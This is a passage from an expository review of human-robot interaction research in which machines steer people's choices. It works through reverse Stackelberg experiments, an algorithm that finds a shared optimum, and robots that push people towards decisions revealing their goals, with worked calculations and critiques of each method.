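The third machine used the same kind of rule but did not estimate the person's reactions. It played one trial with its current slope and another with a slightly different one, compared its cost in the two, and moved the slope in the direction of the lower cost. For a person who responds perfectly, the machine's cost is 0.020 at a slope of 1 and 0.026 at a slope of 1.1, so it would lower the slope, to about 0.88 with the step size in the experiment.

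This process should settle at a slope of 5/11, where the person moves to zero and the machine's cost is as low as possible. When h and m are both zero, moving right directly raises the person's cost at a rate of 2/15 per unit, while each unit increase in m lowers it at a rate of 22/75. If m rises by 5/11 for each unit she moves, the two effects cancel, so she has no reason to move in either direction.

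In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the machine, as leader, commits to a rule for responding to whatever the follower does, rather than to an action as in an ordinary leader-follower game. It chooses the rule so that the follower's best choice is also the one that best serves the machine's objective.

Over ten rounds, people moved from the human-led equilibrium to around the machine's optimum. Their final positions didn't differ significantly from zero (P = 0.07). However, the 2023 version reports a t of 2.1 and an effect size of 0.7 for this test, which would imply nine participants, not 20, because t should equal the effect size times the square root of the number of participants. With 20 participants, a t of 2.1 would be right at the usual threshold for significance. The movement away from the human-led equilibrium was much clearer, and Chasnov and colleagues saw the same pattern when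 they changed the starting slope, the machine's optimum and the form of the cost functions.

In theory, the person's cost is 0.096 at the machine's optimum, up from 0.080 at the human-led equilibrium where she began. She is still better off than at the Nash equilibrium, where her cost would be 0.144.

### Influence without a model of the person

None of the three machines estimated the person's objective, whereas Hafs and colleagues' exoskeleton estimates the wearer's costs as she moves. The machine that steered people to its own optimum had no model of them. It used its own cost function and kept whatever changes lowered that cost, so a machine can influence people strategically without a strategic model of them. The machine that did estimate people's reactions ended up with a worse outcome than it started with, because its model didn't include how they would adapt to a new rule.

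A complete model would still have been useful, because a machine given the person's cost function could have calculated the slope of 5/11 before the first trial. This one needed 20 trials and nearly seven minutes. The experiments were safe because a bad trial only made a bar taller, but a car can't safely test merging rules on other drivers.

The method also relies on the person treating each trial separately. If she had held the cursor at 0.2 in every trial, whatever the bar did, the machine's cost would have been lowest at a slope of 1, so the machine would have stayed very close to that slope and her cost would have stayed close to 0.080. People had little chance to discover this in a short session with a machine whose actions they couldn't see. Chasnov and colleagues say people could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning at its level, but they saw no sign of this. The drivers in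 Sagheb and colleagues' study learned to resist a car's influence, but they could see the car and met it 36 times.

### Reaching the person's optimum

The same technique can work in the person's favour. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, studied a game in which both sides have the same cost but only the person can see it, as in an assistance game. Most solutions to assistance games infer the hidden objective, but this machine only looks for the pair of actions that minimises the cost.

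The machine starts with a guess at the best pair and tests it in two trials. Suppose the shared cost is ½h² + ½m², as in the experiment, and the machine guesses h = 0 and m = 0.6. The best value is actually 0 for both.

1. In one trial, the machine keeps m at 0.6. The person chooses her best position, which is 0, and this becomes the new guess for h.
2. In the other trial, the machine lets m move with her, so that m = h + 0.6. She now has some control over m, and she uses it. Her cost is lowest when she moves to −0.3, which brings m down to 0.3. This becomes the new guess for m.

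In the next round, m falls to 0.15, and the error keeps halving. She accepts moving to −0.3 only because it pulls m closer to where she wants it, and the machine takes the result as its next guess. A push on a robot arm can give the robot similar information.

Eighty people played this version, ten for each of eight starting guesses. Another 60 played versions in which one or both sides had two-dimensional actions. In all of these versions, the machine's guess moved quickly towards the true minimum and closely matched simulations.

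The method assumes that people respond optimally to the current rule and that the machine shares their cost function. Isa and colleagues also prescribed that cost function, so the experiments don't show that the method would find what someone privately prefers. The number of trials could also be a problem, because the machine tests each combination of a human dimension and a machine dimension separately. With two dimensions on each side, a round took five trials of 25 seconds, so ten rounds took about 20 minutes. With five on each side, a round would take 26 trials.

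Isa and colleagues leave it to future work to find conditions that guarantee convergence. Such conditions are needed because, with a shared cost of ½h² − 2hm + 2.05m² and the same settings, the guesses would get worse over successive rounds even if the person responded perfectly. Smaller steps would fix this example, but the machine would then take far longer to find the minimum.

One proposed use of the algorithm is in exoskeletons, where the goal might be to minimise the energy a person uses when walking. Engineers already tune such devices by measuring people's breathing. An algorithm that needed to measure only their movements would be more convenient, provided that people settle on their best response within each trial.

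### Steering people towards choices that reveal their goal

A robot can also steer someone in order to find out what she wants. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for "critical decision points", which are situations where people with different goals would do different things next. Their robot has a list of possible goals and, for each one, a bank of policies describing how someone might pursue it. The general measure for a situation s is

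M(s) = the sum, over every pair of goals, of D(p₁, p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of each next action for people with the two goals, averaged over the policies in each bank, and D is a distance between them. A situation is a critical decision point if M is above a chosen threshold.

For example, suppose that everyone making oatmeal or a parfait would fetch a spoon next. The two sets of probabilities are the same, so M is 0 and the robot learns nothing about the dish by watching. Now suppose that 90% of people making oatmeal would fetch salt next and 10% sugar, and that the figures are reversed for a parfait. If D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, M is 0.8. A robot that began with even odds would be 90% sure of the dish after seeing the person's next move.

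To reach such a situation, the robot simulates several turns ahead and scores each outcome for task progress and for how much it would reveal. In the cooking task, a person and a robot take turns to make one of 30 dishes, and the robot favours actions that are useful for many of them. If it fetches the remaining ingredients that a salad and a stew have in common, the person soon has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan. This works partly because neither of them may wait.

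Ghose and colleagues tested the robot on all 30 recipes with a simulated person. A dish took 18.7 steps on average if nobody wasted any, and these were the average numbers of extra steps:

| Robot's method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Maximising information about the goal | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
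| Bayesian Delegation, which infers the goal but doesn't steer the person | 11.0 |

The second method adapts the one that Sadigh's car used to probe drivers. It is more like the new robot's method than the names suggest, because in the kitchen both score a possible future by how much it would change the robot's belief about the dish. The preference for generally useful actions probably explains much of the difference in extra steps, since it keeps the robot from committing to the wrong dish while it is still unsure. But that preference isn't enough by itself, since a robot with nothing else avoided committing to any dish and wasted more steps.

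The simulated person never made a mistake or changed her mind, and the robot's goal predictor had trained on sequences generated from the same recipes. Ghose and colleagues also cooked two dishes with a real robot arm, but one of the researchers played the person. The new method took one extra step on one dish and three on the other, while the other methods took between seven and ten. Neither setting included independent participants, so it isn't known how people would react to a robot that leaves them the choices that reveal their goal.

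### A hider who wants to conceal the goal

In the second task, a seeker robot tries to catch a hider heading for one of several hiding places. The two can see each other only some of the time. When the hider spots the seeker, he makes an evasive move and then returns to his route. The seeker exploits this by showing itself to drive the hider towards a critical decision point. It then moves out of sight and watches which way he goes.

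In simulation, this seeker caught the hider faster on all four maps than a seeker that explored at random or one that chased the hider. Ghose and colleagues then tested the seeker with two real wheeled robots, with a researcher driving the hider along set routes. The seeker took 27 time steps on average to catch it, while random exploration took 39 steps longer and chasing took 24 steps longer.

The hider avoids being caught but never tries to conceal where he is going. He follows one policy for the whole game and always makes the same evasive move. A person who knew the seeker was watching for his next turn might choose that turn to mislead the seeker.

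Suppose the hider reaches a fork with a hiding place on each side, and the seeker has time to check only one. The hider scores 1 if the seeker checks the wrong one. He can bluff by turning the wrong way and doubling back, which lowers his score by 0.2. If the seeker trusts the turn, a hider who doesn't bluff is caught and scores 0, while one who bluffs escapes and scores 0.8. If the seeker expects every hider to bluff, it checks the side opposite the turn, and hiders who don't bluff escape instead.

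At equilibrium, the hider bluffs half the time, and the seeker follows the turn 60% of the time. The seeker then can't infer anything from the turn about where the hider is going, yet the fork would get the highest possible score on M if the policy bank contained only honest routes. Ghose and colleagues' seeker would do even worse, because it would become confident in the wrong hiding place every time the hider bluffed.

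In this example, bluffing stops being worthwhile if the penalty for doubling back is more than 1. A seeker facing a hider like this would therefore do better to drive him towards a fork where a false turn carries a large penalty. M can't identify such forks, because it measures how differently people with different goals would act but doesn't include the penalty they would incur by imitating one another.
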